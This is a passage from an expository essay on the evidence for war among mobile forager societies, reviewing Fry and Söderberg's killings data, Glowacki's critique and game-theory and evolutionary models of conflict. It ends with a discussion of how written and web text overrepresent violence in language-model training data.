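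Pacification, the suppression of local fighting by a colonial or national government, greatly affects such ratings. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* reports that among unpacified societies of all kinds, including farmers and herders, fewer than 10 per cent rarely or never had war, and more than 70 per cent had it every year, every season or constantly. Researchers who leave out pacified societies get a more accurate picture of life without a state, but they also exclude some of the best-described peoples.

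### Fry and Söderberg's 148 killings

In a 2006 book, the anthropologist Douglas Fry rated 62 per cent of mobile forager societies as not making war. Every settled, hierarchical forager society in the comparison did make war, as did every society of horse-riding hunters. Ember had found little or no war in only 10 per cent of foragers, so the result clearly depends on which foragers a survey includes.

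Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, then listed individual killings instead of rating whole societies, so they could examine each case before deciding whether to call it war. They started from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 well-described societies from around the world, and used other researchers' published ratings, rather than their own judgment, to pick out the 21 mobile forager societies. For each society they read only the texts that earlier researchers had singled out as its earliest good descriptions. They recorded every killing, the number of killers and victims, how these people were related and what the dispute was about.

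The list has 148 lethal events, each of which could have several victims. The texts made clear who killed whom in 135 of them. One person killed one other in 55 per cent of these, several people killed one person in 23 per cent, and several people killed more than one in 22 per cent.

Half of the 148 lethal events arose from disputes between individuals. Men fought over a particular woman, relatives hunted down a murderer, husbands killed their wives, and people killed over insults or stolen honey. Disputes between groups led to 50 events (34 per cent), only two of which were over borders or resources, such as a fruit tree.

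The Tiwi of northern Australia account for 69 of the 148 events on the list and for 38 of the 50 between groups. Of the 69 Tiwi events, 27 belonged to seven chains of killings. Of the other 79 events, only 15 per cent were between groups, and 64 per cent had one killer and one victim.

Fry and Söderberg found no killings by more than one person in ten of the 21 societies, and no killings at all in three. They concluded that most killings among mobile foragers were homicides, a few were feuds and only a minority were acts of war. They also argued that the findings contradict the idea that people have an evolved tendency to form coalitions and kill their neighbours. Journalists quickly reported the wider claim, for example in Scientific American's *New Study of Foragers Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots*.

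The paper gives nine reasons to expect little war among mobile foragers. Their groups are small and change membership often, so most people have relatives in neighbouring bands. Nobody has the authority to order anyone else to fight. They store little food that others could steal, captives would be hard to hold while moving camp, and people who quarrel can simply separate. The economist Samuel Bowles (2013) replies in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* that street gangs share several of these features and still kill one another at high rates. The comparison is partly apt, but gang members can rarely move away from a conflict as foragers can.

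### What counts as a killing between groups

Bowles objects to classifying killings by motive, as Fry and Söderberg do. They may record a killing as personal revenge even if several men from one band killed a man from another to avenge a brother. Bowles argues that the motive hardly matters for studying evolution, because members of one group have cooperated to kill a member of another. Glowacki defines war in much the same way, as does this account. But Fry and Söderberg have a reason to consider motive, because a man who helps a friend kill his wife's lover need not feel any hostility towards the lover's group.

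Later writers have taken several different totals from the same list. *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* puts six family feuds and seven executions of outsiders in categories of their own. Adding the executions to the 50 disputes between groups gives about 38 per cent, the figure in *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*. Glowacki adds 13 events that many researchers would count as fighting between groups, which are most likely the executions and the feuds together, and gets 43 per cent. The same additions can be made for the other 20 societies alone:

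| Events counted as between groups | All 21 societies (148 events) | Without the Tiwi (79 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes between groups only | 33.8% | 15.2% |
| With executions of outsiders | 38.5% | 19.0% |
| With executions and family feuds | 42.6% | 26.6% |

Raymond Hames (2019), in *Pacifying Hunter-Gatherers*, accuses writers on the shallow-roots side of redefining war and of leaving out accounts of it when they compare societies. Hames's reanalysis, cited by Glowacki, removed unclear cases and attributed 50.8 per cent of the deaths to violence between groups. Depending on the definition, the share can therefore range from a third to a half. Leaving out the Tiwi changes the result more. Even on the broadest definition in the table, about three quarters of the killings in the other 20 societies were not between groups.

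These percentages are not violent death rates, because Fry and Söderberg did not record how many people lived in each society or how many years each account covers. A count of 69 events could reflect frequent violence or very thorough recording by the ethnographer. Bowles had included the Tiwi, whom Fry and Söderberg set aside as exceptionally violent, in a sample of eight recent societies and estimated the share of all deaths that came from conflict between groups. The Tiwi's share was below the sample's average, and only two of the eight societies had a lower share.

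### Wars without a body count

Fry and Söderberg recorded a killing only if the text reported a specific one, so an ethnographer's description of how a people went to war added nothing to their list if it gave no number of dead. Glowacki's most damaging criticism is that this method in effect gave a score of zero to a society with a documented practice of war but no body count, when the right entry was "not available".

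The list includes only one event from the Yukaghir of Siberia, a case of cannibalism during a famine. But Waldemar Jochelson's 1926 ethnography also describes armed expeditions against the neighbouring Tungus and a constant lookout for Tungus or Koryak to kill. Villages posted watchmen in case of raids. In one attack, the raiders killed a watchman and the sleeping warriors and seized the camp. Jochelson adds that the Yukaghir did not send such expeditions against one another, so the book is evidence of peace among the Yukaghir as well as war with outsiders.

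Fry and Söderberg found three killings among the Kaska of north-western Canada, none of them between groups. But their source, John Honigmann's ethnography, describes how Kaska men prepared for a raid, began fighting as soon as they met the enemy and took scalps with stone knives. They also captured women and made them their wives, at first watching them closely or tying them up so they couldn't escape. This counts against one of Fry and Söderberg's reasons for expecting little war, which was that captives are difficult to hold.

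Fry and Söderberg's list includes two killings from the Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, both within one tribe and each committed by one person. A. R. Radcliffe-Brown's classic book on the islanders describes war parties that rushed a camp at dawn, shot as many men as they could and left within minutes. Such attacks could continue for years, though the two sides more often made peace after one or two. Bowles found a clearer omission. The same book reports that one tribe, the Jarawa, killed four people in raids on other islanders between 1872 and 1902. Because the book gives the number of deaths, they belonged on the list even by Fry and Söderberg's own rule.

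Some of the other texts were poor sources on war deaths. The main source on the Slave, another Canadian people, is 33 pages long and says at the start that nobody knows how they lived before contact with Europeans, though it then discusses their past wars. The source on the Paiute is a book about sorcery, about 100 pages long, which mentions armour, scalps and raids that made it dangerous for families to travel alone. Many ethnographers also arrived decades after a government had stopped the fighting. The people they interviewed could explain how raids used to work, but often could not say how many people had died in a particular raid.

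Fry and Söderberg's list may still be a fair record of the killings that ethnographers described individually. It shows that personal quarrels were a common cause of death among mobile foragers, which neither side disputes. But their case against widespread war relies heavily on the ten societies with no group killings, and an ethnographer's failure to count the dead is poor evidence that nobody died. Homicides may also be easier to count than war deaths, because people tell stories about a murder in camp and name those involved.

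Glowacki's descriptions have the opposite limitation. They show that a society knew how to make war and had done so, but not how often, because a general account of raiding could be based on frequent raids or on a few that everyone remembered. They are still enough to refute the claim that mobile foragers generally lacked war. Glowacki does not use them to argue that war was frequent, and accepts that it may have been rare in some of these societies and common in others.

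### The case for shallow roots

Those who doubt that war is ancient raise strong objections to the evidence for it. In *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, Richard Lee (2018), who began living with the !Kung of the Kalahari in 1963, argues that writers such as Pinker made foragers look warlike by including societies that were not mobile foragers. In a 2007 talk, Pinker showed high death rates for seven supposed hunter-gatherer societies, but six of them grew crops. Only the Murngin of Australia were foragers. Pinker's 2011 book separates farmers from foragers more carefully, but by Lee's count only five of the 27 non-state societies in its table of war deaths even roughly qualify as mobile foragers.

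Some real hunter-gatherers are also poor models for life before farming. The mounted hunters of the American plains fought often, as did the settled, unequal societies of California and the north-west coast. But there were no mounted foragers in prehistory, and Lee sees no trace of stockaded villages before farming. Lee thinks war became common only after people settled down, accumulated property and grew in number.

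Lee also warns that colonial expansion created some of the violence that ethnographers later recorded. This is Brian Ferguson and Neil Whitehead's "tribal zone" argument that an expanding state can cause war among peoples well beyond the territory it controls. The Nharo San of southern Africa, for example, were famous fighters in the nineteenth century, when armed settlers were taking their land. The death counts for two societies in Bowles's sample include deaths from such clashes. Bowles replies that dropping both societies would reduce the average share of deaths from conflict between groups only from 14 to 11 per cent. That answers the objection about settlers, but not the complaint that the remaining societies are a poor sample of mobile foragers.

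The shallow-roots view allows for violent foragers. Lee and colleagues recorded 25 homicides among the !Kung over 50 years, a rate like that of a violent American city. But the !Kung fought no wars in the twentieth century. Fry and Söderberg (2014), in *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux*, describe getting along with neighbours as the default for mobile foragers. They also reject the assumption that contact with states always makes foragers more peaceful, since newcomers often brought alcohol, which increased violence.

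The sociologist Tibor Rutar (2023), in *The prehistory of violence and war*, reviewed work from both sides of the debate and reached a view closer to Fry's than to Pinker's. Rutar concluded that probably only a minority of mobile forager societies had war, and possibly almost none, while killings between individuals were more common. He attributes the dispute partly to different definitions and to grouping mobile foragers with settled ones, but more to differences in sampling and sources. On sampling and sources he favours Fry and Söderberg, because they took their societies from a standard list and used recognised early texts.

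Glowacki's criticism weakens that advantage, because a careful sample of societies cannot make up for a coding rule that misses much of the war in the texts. In a later blog post, *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, Rutar still argues that war was much rarer among early foragers than Pinker implies, but is "less sure" of Fry's results after reading Glowacki. His other evidence includes Ferguson's re-examination of Pinker's prehistoric cases, which would drop several because they duplicate others or contain only one violent death.

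Other writers make much stronger claims than Fry and Lee. The anthropologist Leslie Sponsel, for example, calls it a scientific fact that nonviolent and peaceful societies have been the norm throughout prehistory and history. The ethnographic record cannot support this, since some of the peoples whom Lee and Fry regard as unwarlike have many homicides, and the surveys by Wright and Ember found very few societies without war.

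Fry replied to Glowacki in 2025, and Glowacki responded that March with the comment *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war*. In a 2026 interview on the podcast On Humans, Fry again argued that aggression is ancient but war is not. Glowacki also thinks that war among foragers was usually small in scale and that settled life and hierarchy often made it more intense, which brings their views closer. The comment's claim that mobile foragers took part in war is compatible with Lee's view that they did so less than farmers.

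### Which foragers resemble our ancestors?

Wars among recent foragers are evidence about the distant past only if those foragers lived somewhat as our ancestors did. Many of the best-known peaceful foragers had powerful neighbours. The Semai of Malaysia, for example, appear to avoid violence between groups partly because they fear the peoples around them. Some Mbuti of central Africa get as much as 60 per cent of their calories through trade with farmers, so fighting those farmers would threaten their food supply. Many !Kung men had herded cattle, and Lee's informants knew of raids in the time of their distant grandparents. Some anthropologists call such groups refugees, because stronger societies drove them into forests and deserts that nobody else wanted.

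Given this criticism, the three societies in which Fry and Söderberg found no killings are not good evidence that foragers left to themselves live without killing. Glowacki classes two of them, the Mbuti and the Semang of Malaysia, as refugees or as enclaves within a larger society. The third is the Micmac of eastern Canada, whose ethnographer describes them ambushing enemies and carrying home their scalps.

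Glowacki prefers to study foragers whose neighbours were also foragers, as in Australia before colonisation, the Andaman Islands and parts of North America. Australia is the best case because hunter-gatherers occupied the whole continent. Glowacki and Richard Wrangham had earlier examined six regions where foragers lived among foragers, and found signs of war in all six, such as ambushes, raids or border zones that people avoided. They did not report how frequent or deadly the fighting was. Among the Walbiri of Australia, neighbouring groups raided one another but also met between raids for trade and ritual.

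On this view, setting the Tiwi aside as untypical looks like a mistake, because they are one of the few societies in Fry and Söderberg's sample that lived among other foragers. But the Aranda, the other Australian people in the sample, account for only five killings, so living among foragers does not by itself explain the Tiwi total. Colonists also reached Australia before ethnographers did, so even the best case does not show foragers unaffected by colonization.

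The two sides disagree about whether outsiders make the record look more or less violent. Bowles points out that all 21 societies were at least formally under the authority of a state when ethnographers described them, and that states try to stop other people from fighting. In northern Alaska, the Iñupiaq fought one another very often before the state took control. In Lee's examples, colonists caused violence instead. Both effects are plausible at different times, because settlers who are seizing land provoke fighting and the government that follows them suppresses it. An ethnographer who arrives early may therefore see more war than was normal before contact, and one who arrives 50 years later may see much less.

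It is also unclear whether our ancestors were mostly mobile. Bowles argues that settled foragers were common on rich coasts and rivers long before farming, and that leaving them out biases the estimate of warfare downwards. Recent settled foragers often fought. Glowacki adds the example of Kalambo Falls in Zambia, where someone cut and joined two logs about 476,000 years ago, perhaps for a platform or dwelling. But a wooden structure is weak evidence of settled life, and even weaker evidence of relations between neighbouring groups.

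The archaeologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli reject recent foragers altogether as models for prehistoric war. That would leave only archaeological evidence, from which we can learn almost nothing about war during most of our species' existence. A more moderate position is that ethnographies show how mobile foragers can behave in various circumstances. They lived in peace with some neighbours and raided others, and it is difficult to know which circumstances were most common 100,000 years ago.

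### Counting deaths and reading descriptions

A count of killings can make a people look either more or less violent than a written description does. In 1959 Elizabeth Marshall Thomas published *The Harmless People*, a memoir of life with the !Kung. Lee admired the book but then documented the 25 homicides, and Thomas later conceded that the title may have been misleading. Her warm description had concealed a good deal of killing that Lee's count revealed. The reverse happened with the Yukaghir, where the count included only one death but the book about them described a war at length.

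The descriptions are selective as well. Glowacki suggests that ethnographers are more likely to write about war than about its absence, which would make a peaceful decade easy to miss. Even so, Radcliffe-Brown's book on the Andaman Islanders describes both the dawn raids and a ceremony in which former enemies wept together and exchanged weapons. A coder looking for killings would leave out the ceremony and any raid without a stated number of dead.

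A language model trained on such a book learns from both passages, whether or not the author counted the dead. Its training data may also include later articles that list two killings among the Andamanese or cite the islanders as proof that foragers made war. These articles are shorter than the ethnographies and easier to find online, so a model could easily learn more from the argument about the Andamanese than from the original account of their lives.

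## What the record of violence says about human dispositions

Two populations equally disposed to violence can have very different violent death rates if one has better weapons, more hostile neighbours or nowhere to flee. The estimate of roughly 100 killings per 100,000 foragers a year is therefore compatible with several views of how violent humans are by disposition.

### Rare attacks that often kill

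In their Works in Progress article, Halstead and Thomson argue that foragers died violently as often as they did mainly because human attacks are so deadly. The rate of killing is a product of two things:

killings per person per year = attacks per person per year × chance that an attack kills

By that estimate, chimpanzees are more than 150 times as likely as people to start violence against one another. For a human group and a chimpanzee group to have the same rate of killing, each human attack would have to be about 150 times as likely to kill. This is plausible because people have thin skin, weak muscles and helpless infants, and a sleeping camp has no defence against spears or poisoned arrows. People can also plan an ambush well ahead and pretend to be friendly until the victim turns away.

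In other apes, too, more frequent fighting does not always mean more deaths. Glowacki points out that male bonobos fight one another more often than male chimpanzees do, but that nobody has reported bonobos killing a member of another group. Someone who compared the two species only by deaths would wrongly conclude that chimpanzees are more aggressive from day to day.

So a high death rate is poor evidence that people like to fight, but that doesn't mean they are reluctant to kill. Halstead and Thomson count planning and deceit among the reasons human attacks are deadly, yet somebody who plans an ambush wants the victim dead. A quarrel that escalates into violence and a murder prepared for a week each count as one attack in the formula, though they suggest very different dispositions.

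### Hot and cold aggression

The primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is an emotional response to a threat, such as lashing out at an insult. Proactive aggression is a deliberate attack in pursuit of a goal. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, Wrangham argues that humans have little reactive aggression, like bonobos, and a lot of proactive aggression, like chimpanzees. On this view, the debate over whether humans are naturally gentle or naturally violent is misconceived, because each side is right about one kind of aggression.

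Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that proactive and reactive aggression involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them. Breeders can produce rats with high proactive and low reactive aggression, so natural selection could have produced the same combination in humans.

Wrangham attributes the human combination of traits to the execution of bullies. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, he proposes that shortly before 300,000 years ago people became able to plan together to kill a domineering male and do so safely. Over many generations this would have removed hot-tempered men, and the lighter build of early *Homo sapiens* resembles the changes that domestication produces in animals. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that 42 per cent of the recent hunter-gatherer groups in his sample were known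 to have executed people for bullying or intimidation. But Wrangham admits, in a passage quoted in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, that it is impossible to work out how common executions were in the distant past, so although they could explain the combination of traits, nobody can show that there were enough of them.

Halstead and Thomson agree with Wrangham that people are seldom aggressive in daily life, but they reject his claim in *Demonic Males* that men have an innate propensity to gang up and kill their rivals in other groups. Such attacks would benefit the attackers only if they ran little risk, but the victims' relatives usually want revenge. Revenge motivated 70 per cent of killings in one study of Amazonian societies, and 61 per cent of the military actions in a database of more than 1,000 from small-scale societies in New Guinea. Halstead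 and Thomson conclude that human violence is largely retaliatory rather than aggressive.

The figures are weaker support than they look. Many peoples in these two regions farm, and a revenge party's journey of several days to surprise a killer's relatives is the kind of planned group attack that Wrangham describes. The fear of revenge is a better argument, since it would make regular raiding dangerous.

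However, even rare raids could have shaped human psychology. Glowacki compares war to predation, since an animal that seldom meets a predator can still evolve to be wary of one. If raiders on balance had more children over a long enough period, selection could have left people predisposed to use coalitions for violence "when conditions are appropriate". The death rate in a peaceful century would not reveal such a disposition.

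### How people who prefer peace can end up at war

In a Hobbesian trap, fear is enough to cause war, even if neither side wants conquest. Suppose two neighbouring groups must each decide whether to keep the peace or attack, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one group's payoffs in made-up units, and the neighbour's work the same way.

| | Neighbour keeps the peace | Neighbour attacks |
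|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 2 | 1 |

Lasting peace is the best outcome for both groups. But if a group thinks its neighbour will keep the peace with probability *p*, keeping the peace is worth 3*p* on average, while attacking is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping the peace is the better choice only if *p* is above 50 per cent.

At 60 per cent trust, peace is worth 1.8 and attacking 1.6. If a suspicious death lowers the group's trust to 40 per cent, peace is worth 1.2 and attacking 1.4. The group then goes to war, though its preferences haven't changed. The neighbours can make the same calculation, so each side also has to worry about how frightened the other is.

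Deadlier weapons make the trap worse. If a surprise attack would nearly wipe the group out, so that being struck is worth −2 instead of 0, the group needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that its neighbour will stay peaceful before peace is the better choice. Human lethality may therefore cause some attacks as well as make them deadlier.

Being able to leave makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a group can leave, and that leaving is worth 1.5 whatever the neighbour does. Leaving is then better than attacking when trust is below 50 per cent, and keeping the peace is better than either when trust is above 50 per cent, so attacking is never the best choice. Mobile foragers could often leave, but farmers had much more to lose, so for them leaving might be worth only 0.5, less than they would get by attacking.

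Halstead and Thomson call the trap a prisoner's dilemma, and *A game of raids* (2024) also proposes using prisoner's dilemmas to study raiding. A prisoner's dilemma is harsher than the game in the table, because attacking is the better choice whatever the neighbour does. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if striking a peaceful neighbour scored 4 instead of 2. Trust would then no longer be enough, because a group certain of its neighbour's goodwill would still gain by attacking.

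Retaliation can keep the peace even then. If one attack ends the peace for good, the attacker gains 1 unit once and loses 2 units in every later round. Attacking therefore brings no net gain if the groups have at least a one-in-three chance of meeting again after each round. Halstead and Thomson think the human taste for revenge probably deterred more violence than it caused. They may be right, but nobody can count the attacks that were prevented by fear of revenge.

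The Waorani of Ecuador, 56 per cent of whom died violently, knew they were in such a trap. They tried exchanging spouses, fleeing, and exterminating their enemies, but their truces kept breaking down. Peace came only after Protestant missionaries arrived and many Waorani embraced Christianity. Other very violent societies have also become peaceful quickly, without overwhelming force from outside. People's expectations of one another are more likely to have changed so fast than their basic desires, although a new religion may have changed both.

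### Could war have made people kinder?

Darwin suggested that tribes with many brave, sympathetic and faithful members would defeat other tribes. If so, war might have helped to produce human kindness, at least towards one's own side. The modern version of this idea is parochial altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to outsiders.

Both traits are puzzling, because altruists give up resources to benefit others, and people who shun outsiders miss out on trade and help. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, used a computer simulation to test whether the two traits could spread together when neither could spread alone. Their simulated population has 20 groups of 26 members per generation. Every member is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant, which makes four types.

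In peacetime, altruism and parochialism both lower a member's payoff. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. Tolerant members gain up to 0.026 from friendly dealings with another group, while parochial members gain nothing. Members with higher payoffs have more children, so selfish, tolerant members become more common.

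War changes this because groups with many parochial altruists replace groups with few, even though a parochial altruist still does worse than a selfish neighbour in the same group. Two groups become hostile if either has enough parochial members, and they are more likely to fight if one has many more fighters than the other. Only parochial altruists fight, because selfish members won't risk their lives and tolerant ones have no quarrel with outsiders. Fourteen per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills many of the surviving losers, including half of them when its share of fighters is 20 percentage points higher than theirs. The winners' children then take over the empty places.

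The simulated population spent most of its time in either a peaceful or a warlike state. In the peaceful state, about 15 per cent of people were altruistic and about 15 per cent were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85 per cent, three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile, and war killed 3.6 per cent of the population each generation. The population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

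The peaceful world in Choi and Bowles's model is also selfish because they left out other ways altruism might spread, in order to isolate the effect of war. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two rival explanations of human cooperation, shared child-rearing and the demands of finding food. The simulation shows that war could have spread altruism, but it doesn't show that altruism needed war.

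Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, then asked whether real wars killed enough people for this to work. He calculated the largest cost, *c\**, that a trait could impose on an altruist and still spread:

*c\** = 4*δλ* × (*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*)

Here *δ* is the share of deaths caused by war, *λ* measures how much additional altruists improve a group's chance of winning, *F* measures how much groups differ genetically, and *n* is the size of a group. Bowles used 0.04 for *F*, 26 for *n* and 2 for *λ*. That value of *λ* means that a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins about 60 per cent of the time. For the Murngin of Australia, where he attributed 20.7 per cent of deaths to war, the limit is 0.133. For the more peaceful Anbara, at 4.5 per cent, it is 0.029. Without competition between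 groups, even a fitness loss of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90 per cent of a group to 10 per cent in 150 generations.

Bowles estimated that war caused 14 per cent of deaths on average. Thomson and Halstead later estimated that all violence before farming caused only 3.4 per cent. If all of those killings were acts of war, the limit would be about 0.022, and if half were, about 0.011. War could then have supported only forms of altruism that reduced the altruist's reproductive success by a fairly small amount.

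Willingness to fight is an exception, because it has no cost in peacetime. In Bowles's example, a fifth of the altruists die in each war their group wins, which makes the cost 0.2*δ*. As wars become rarer, this cost and the limit shrink in the same proportion, so under the formula, bravery in war can spread even if wars are uncommon. But this depends on *λ*, which Bowles says nobody can estimate for hunter-gatherers. He also warns that although war may have been frequent enough to spread a genetic predisposition to altruism, this "does not mean that it did".

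Most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible because of the extra assumptions it needs, according to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025). Choi and Bowles had acknowledged that there was no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that teaching and experience can easily redirect or override hostility to outsiders. The same mathematics can also describe attitudes that people learn from one another, and Bowles expected it to apply even more strongly to these, since groups differ more in culture than in genes.

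### Cooperation as an ingredient of war

A raid requires cooperation, because the raiders have to agree on a plan, keep it secret and trust one another not to run away. *Intergroup conflict*, a review of research on many species, describes evidence that chimpanzees groom one another and share food before they meet another group, which may strengthen the bonds they need in a fight. *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* (De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden, 2015) reports an experiment with 95 people in which generous participants were also the most willing to sacrifice their own money for their group in a conflict.

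A society can therefore have a lot of both cooperation and conflict, or little of either if its members mostly ignore one another. It is more useful to ask separately how people treat members of their own group and how they treat outsiders than to place them on a single scale from conflict to cooperation.

Böhm and colleagues measured altruism and parochialism in 1,121 people across five studies. Participants first divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, as a test of altruism. They then divided money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves, as a test of parochialism. The groups included supporters of two rival German football clubs, Democrats and Republicans in the United States, and the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight their neighbours.

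Among the Germans and Americans, people who were more generous to members of their own group also tended to treat outsiders more equally. About 43 per cent of all the measurements showed someone who was both generous and even-handed, while only 14 per cent showed someone who was generous and mildly favoured their own side. Among the Nyangatom, the two traits were not linked. So kindness does not usually go with hostility to outsiders, though some people combine the two.

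People who combined the two traits were the most willing to pay money to help their own side and harm the other. But the traits, together with age and gender, explained only 12 per cent of the variation in such payments among football fans and 4 per cent among American party supporters. The Americans could also choose to help their own group without hurting anyone, and generous and even-handed people tended to do so. The football fans didn't have that option, so some of them may have harmed their rivals only because they wanted to help their own side.

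Two of the studies looked at real conflicts. Nyangatom who lived near a hostile border were more generous to fellow Nyangatom than those who lived further inland, but no more parochial. American participants favoured their own side slightly more when they saw its conflict with the other group as intense, as some saw the conflict between political parties. The 2007 model doesn't allow bias to vary in this way, because its parochial people are hostile to every other group. Neither study can show that conflict caused the differences, because the researchers could not assign people to experience conflict.

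### The origins of peacemaking

Lasting peace takes more cooperation within a group than war does. In *The evolution of peace*, Glowacki (2022) argues that only humans have durable relationships between unrelated groups in which both sides benefit and depend on one another. He thinks cooperation between groups goes back at least 300,000 years, but that the preconditions for real peace appeared only in the last 100,000.

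Peace is harder than occasional cooperation because everyone has to keep it. A few young men who want captives or prestige can raid a neighbour and bring retaliation on people who knew nothing about it. A group needs ways to stop them, such as respected leaders or agreed punishments. These also help in war, because a leader with the authority to forbid raids can also order them, and two groups at peace can attack a third together. Glowacki calls it an "ironic logic" that whatever makes peace possible also allows wars to become larger and more destructive. Majolo (2024), in *The intertwined nature of peace and war*, similarly thinks that the two probably evolved together.

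The date is disputed. Glowacki relies partly on the lack of evidence for wide trade networks before about 100,000 years ago. Fuentes, Kim and Kissel (2024), in *Capacities for peace, and war, are old and related to Homo construction*, reply that much earlier humans hunted together, exchanged materials and cared for the injured, so they could also have made peace. Conspiring to kill a bully would have required careful talk and trust, as would a truce. These are good reasons to think that people could make peace, but we can't infer from them how often anyone did.

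Fuentes and colleagues also doubt that payoffs capture why people fight. People may feel threatened by a danger that doesn't exist, such as when they blame a child's death on a neighbour's sorcery. In the Hobbesian trap, they would stop trusting the neighbour even though the neighbour had done nothing.

Mifune and co-authors object that Glowacki's analysis leaves out the option of doing nothing. In experiments, people consistently prefer to leave outsiders alone rather than help or attack them. If that is how people usually feel, indifference describes their attitude to strangers better than friendship or hatred does. But indifference is safe in an experiment, because the other group isn't going to attack.

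### A violent few

A death rate also doesn't show how unevenly killings are distributed among people. One study of the !Kung recorded 22 killings over 35 years, 13 of them directly or indirectly connected with two men, Gau and Twi. A member of the tribe described Gau as "like a lion", and Twi's family called him dangerous. Halstead and Thomson suggest that psychiatrists might now consider such men sociopaths. They add that 1 per cent of Sweden's population commits 63 per cent of its violent crime.

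They argue that foragers' dislike of violence gave such men an opportunity, because a man who is willing to kill can take what he wants when nearly everyone else avoids fighting. A whole group can't exploit its neighbours this way as easily, because someone must first persuade the others to join in. This could explain why homicide may have killed more foragers than war did.

The !Kung figures link two men to 13 killings, directly or indirectly, so the men did not necessarily commit all of them. One death can lead to others through revenge. Both men were killed by groups. When a man named /Xashe shot one of them, Twi, with a poisoned arrow, some people tried to suck out the poison, and Twi stabbed a woman and shot her husband. The others took cover and fired arrows at him until he "looked like a porcupine".

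So even when a violent minority does much of the killing, the majority can be dangerous too. Ordinary !Kung killed Twi because they wanted to be safe. A violent man may also do harm beyond the killings themselves, because neighbours who find a body may blame his whole group and trust it less afterwards.

Such men are more dangerous in a hierarchy. Moawa, a chief of the Yanomami, who grow crops in the Amazon, murdered at least 22 people himself, and even his own village despised and feared him. A chief can also keep much of the profit from a raid while others run the risk. Halstead and Thomson think violent leaders were a major reason early farmers killed one another more often than foragers did. Their evidence is mostly examples, and they acknowledge that stored food, crowding and the difficulty of leaving would have increased violence even under decent leaders.

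### When people fight and when they keep the peace

The Walbiri of Australia fought some of their neighbours and were close friends with others. According to the ethnographer Mervyn Meggitt, the Warramunga raided them to abduct women, and sometimes because they were "spoiling for a fight", and Walbiri war parties retaliated. But the Walbiri shared a long border with the Yanmadjari and thought of them as half Walbiri. The two peoples traded, intermarried and held ceremonies together. Meggitt mentions at least 11 other neighbouring groups that were generally at peace with the Walbiri.

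The Walbiri were peaceful in some of their relationships with other groups and warlike in others. The Warramunga raiders wanted captives and excitement, so fear doesn't explain all the fighting. Relationships also varied among the Andaman Islanders, where groups that spoke the same language alternated between war and peace, while groups that spoke different languages were almost always hostile to each other.

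The evidence therefore supports the view that people are capable of both cooperation and organised killing, depending on their circumstances. People are more likely to keep the peace when they expect their neighbours to do the same, will have to deal with them again, or can walk away from a quarrel. Marriage and trade between groups, a common language, and a group's ability to restrain its own violent members also help. People are more likely to attack when they fear a surprise attack and cannot leave, when they can strike a weaker group at little risk, or when the person who decides on war does not have to fight in it.

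These conditions are much better supported than any claim about which disposition is stronger. Nobody knows how often, over most of the last 300,000 years, foragers had trustworthy neighbours and somewhere else to go, so nobody can say whether they mostly lived in peace before farming.

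## What people write down, and how much of it is cooperative

A language model learns about people only from what somebody wrote, and that writing isn't a fair sample of what people do because it leaves out most of ordinary life. Developers then choose which writing to collect, discard some of it, and train the model on other parts several times. Any of these choices can shift the balance between cooperation and conflict, and they don't all shift it in the same direction.

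### Who did the writing

Writing is about 5,000 years old, so it covers less than 2 per cent of our species' existence. The mobile foragers at the centre of the debate about the origins of war had no writing, and visitors wrote nearly everything we can read about them. The people who could write lived under rulers, with taxes, courts and armies, and for most of those 5,000 years they were a small minority even there. When they described how people behave, they were nearly always describing people who lived under a state.

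Most of the earliest clay tablets from Mesopotamia are accounts of grain, animals and labour. Kings later had their victories carved in stone, while their clerks continued to write receipts. People tend to put an agreement in writing when they may need to prove it, as when strangers trade on credit. A forager who gives away half an antelope leaves no document. Written records are therefore better evidence of cooperation between people who don't fully trust each other than between people who do.

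Collecting text from the web narrows the range of writers again. *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) reports that 93 per cent of an early OpenAI training set was in English. About 60 per cent of the set came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that then went back only eight years. Only half of the world's population had internet access, and most of them were fairly young. These figures are several years old, but web text still comes only from people who are online.

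Most of these writers have lived in unusually safe times. In the first two decades of this century, killing was less than a tenth as common worldwide as Thomson and Halstead estimate it was among foragers before farming. If people wrote about events in proportion to how often they happened, killing would hardly appear on the web.

### How rare events come to fill the record

People seldom mention what their listeners already assume. They don't tell a friend, for example, that the neighbours didn't attack anyone today. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a rule of conversation, which is to say as much as the other person needs and no more. As a result, unusual events get far more mentions than routine ones, which researchers who study text call reporting bias.

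Suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 is violent, and that people are 500 times likelier to record a violent encounter than a peaceful one. Out of a million encounters, 1,000 are violent and 999,000 are peaceful. If people record 1 in 1,000 of the peaceful encounters, they record half of the violent ones. The archive then contains 999 peaceful encounters and 500 violent ones, so about a third of its records are of violence.

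In general, if *p* is the true share of encounters that are violent and *r* is how many times likelier people are to record a violent one, then:

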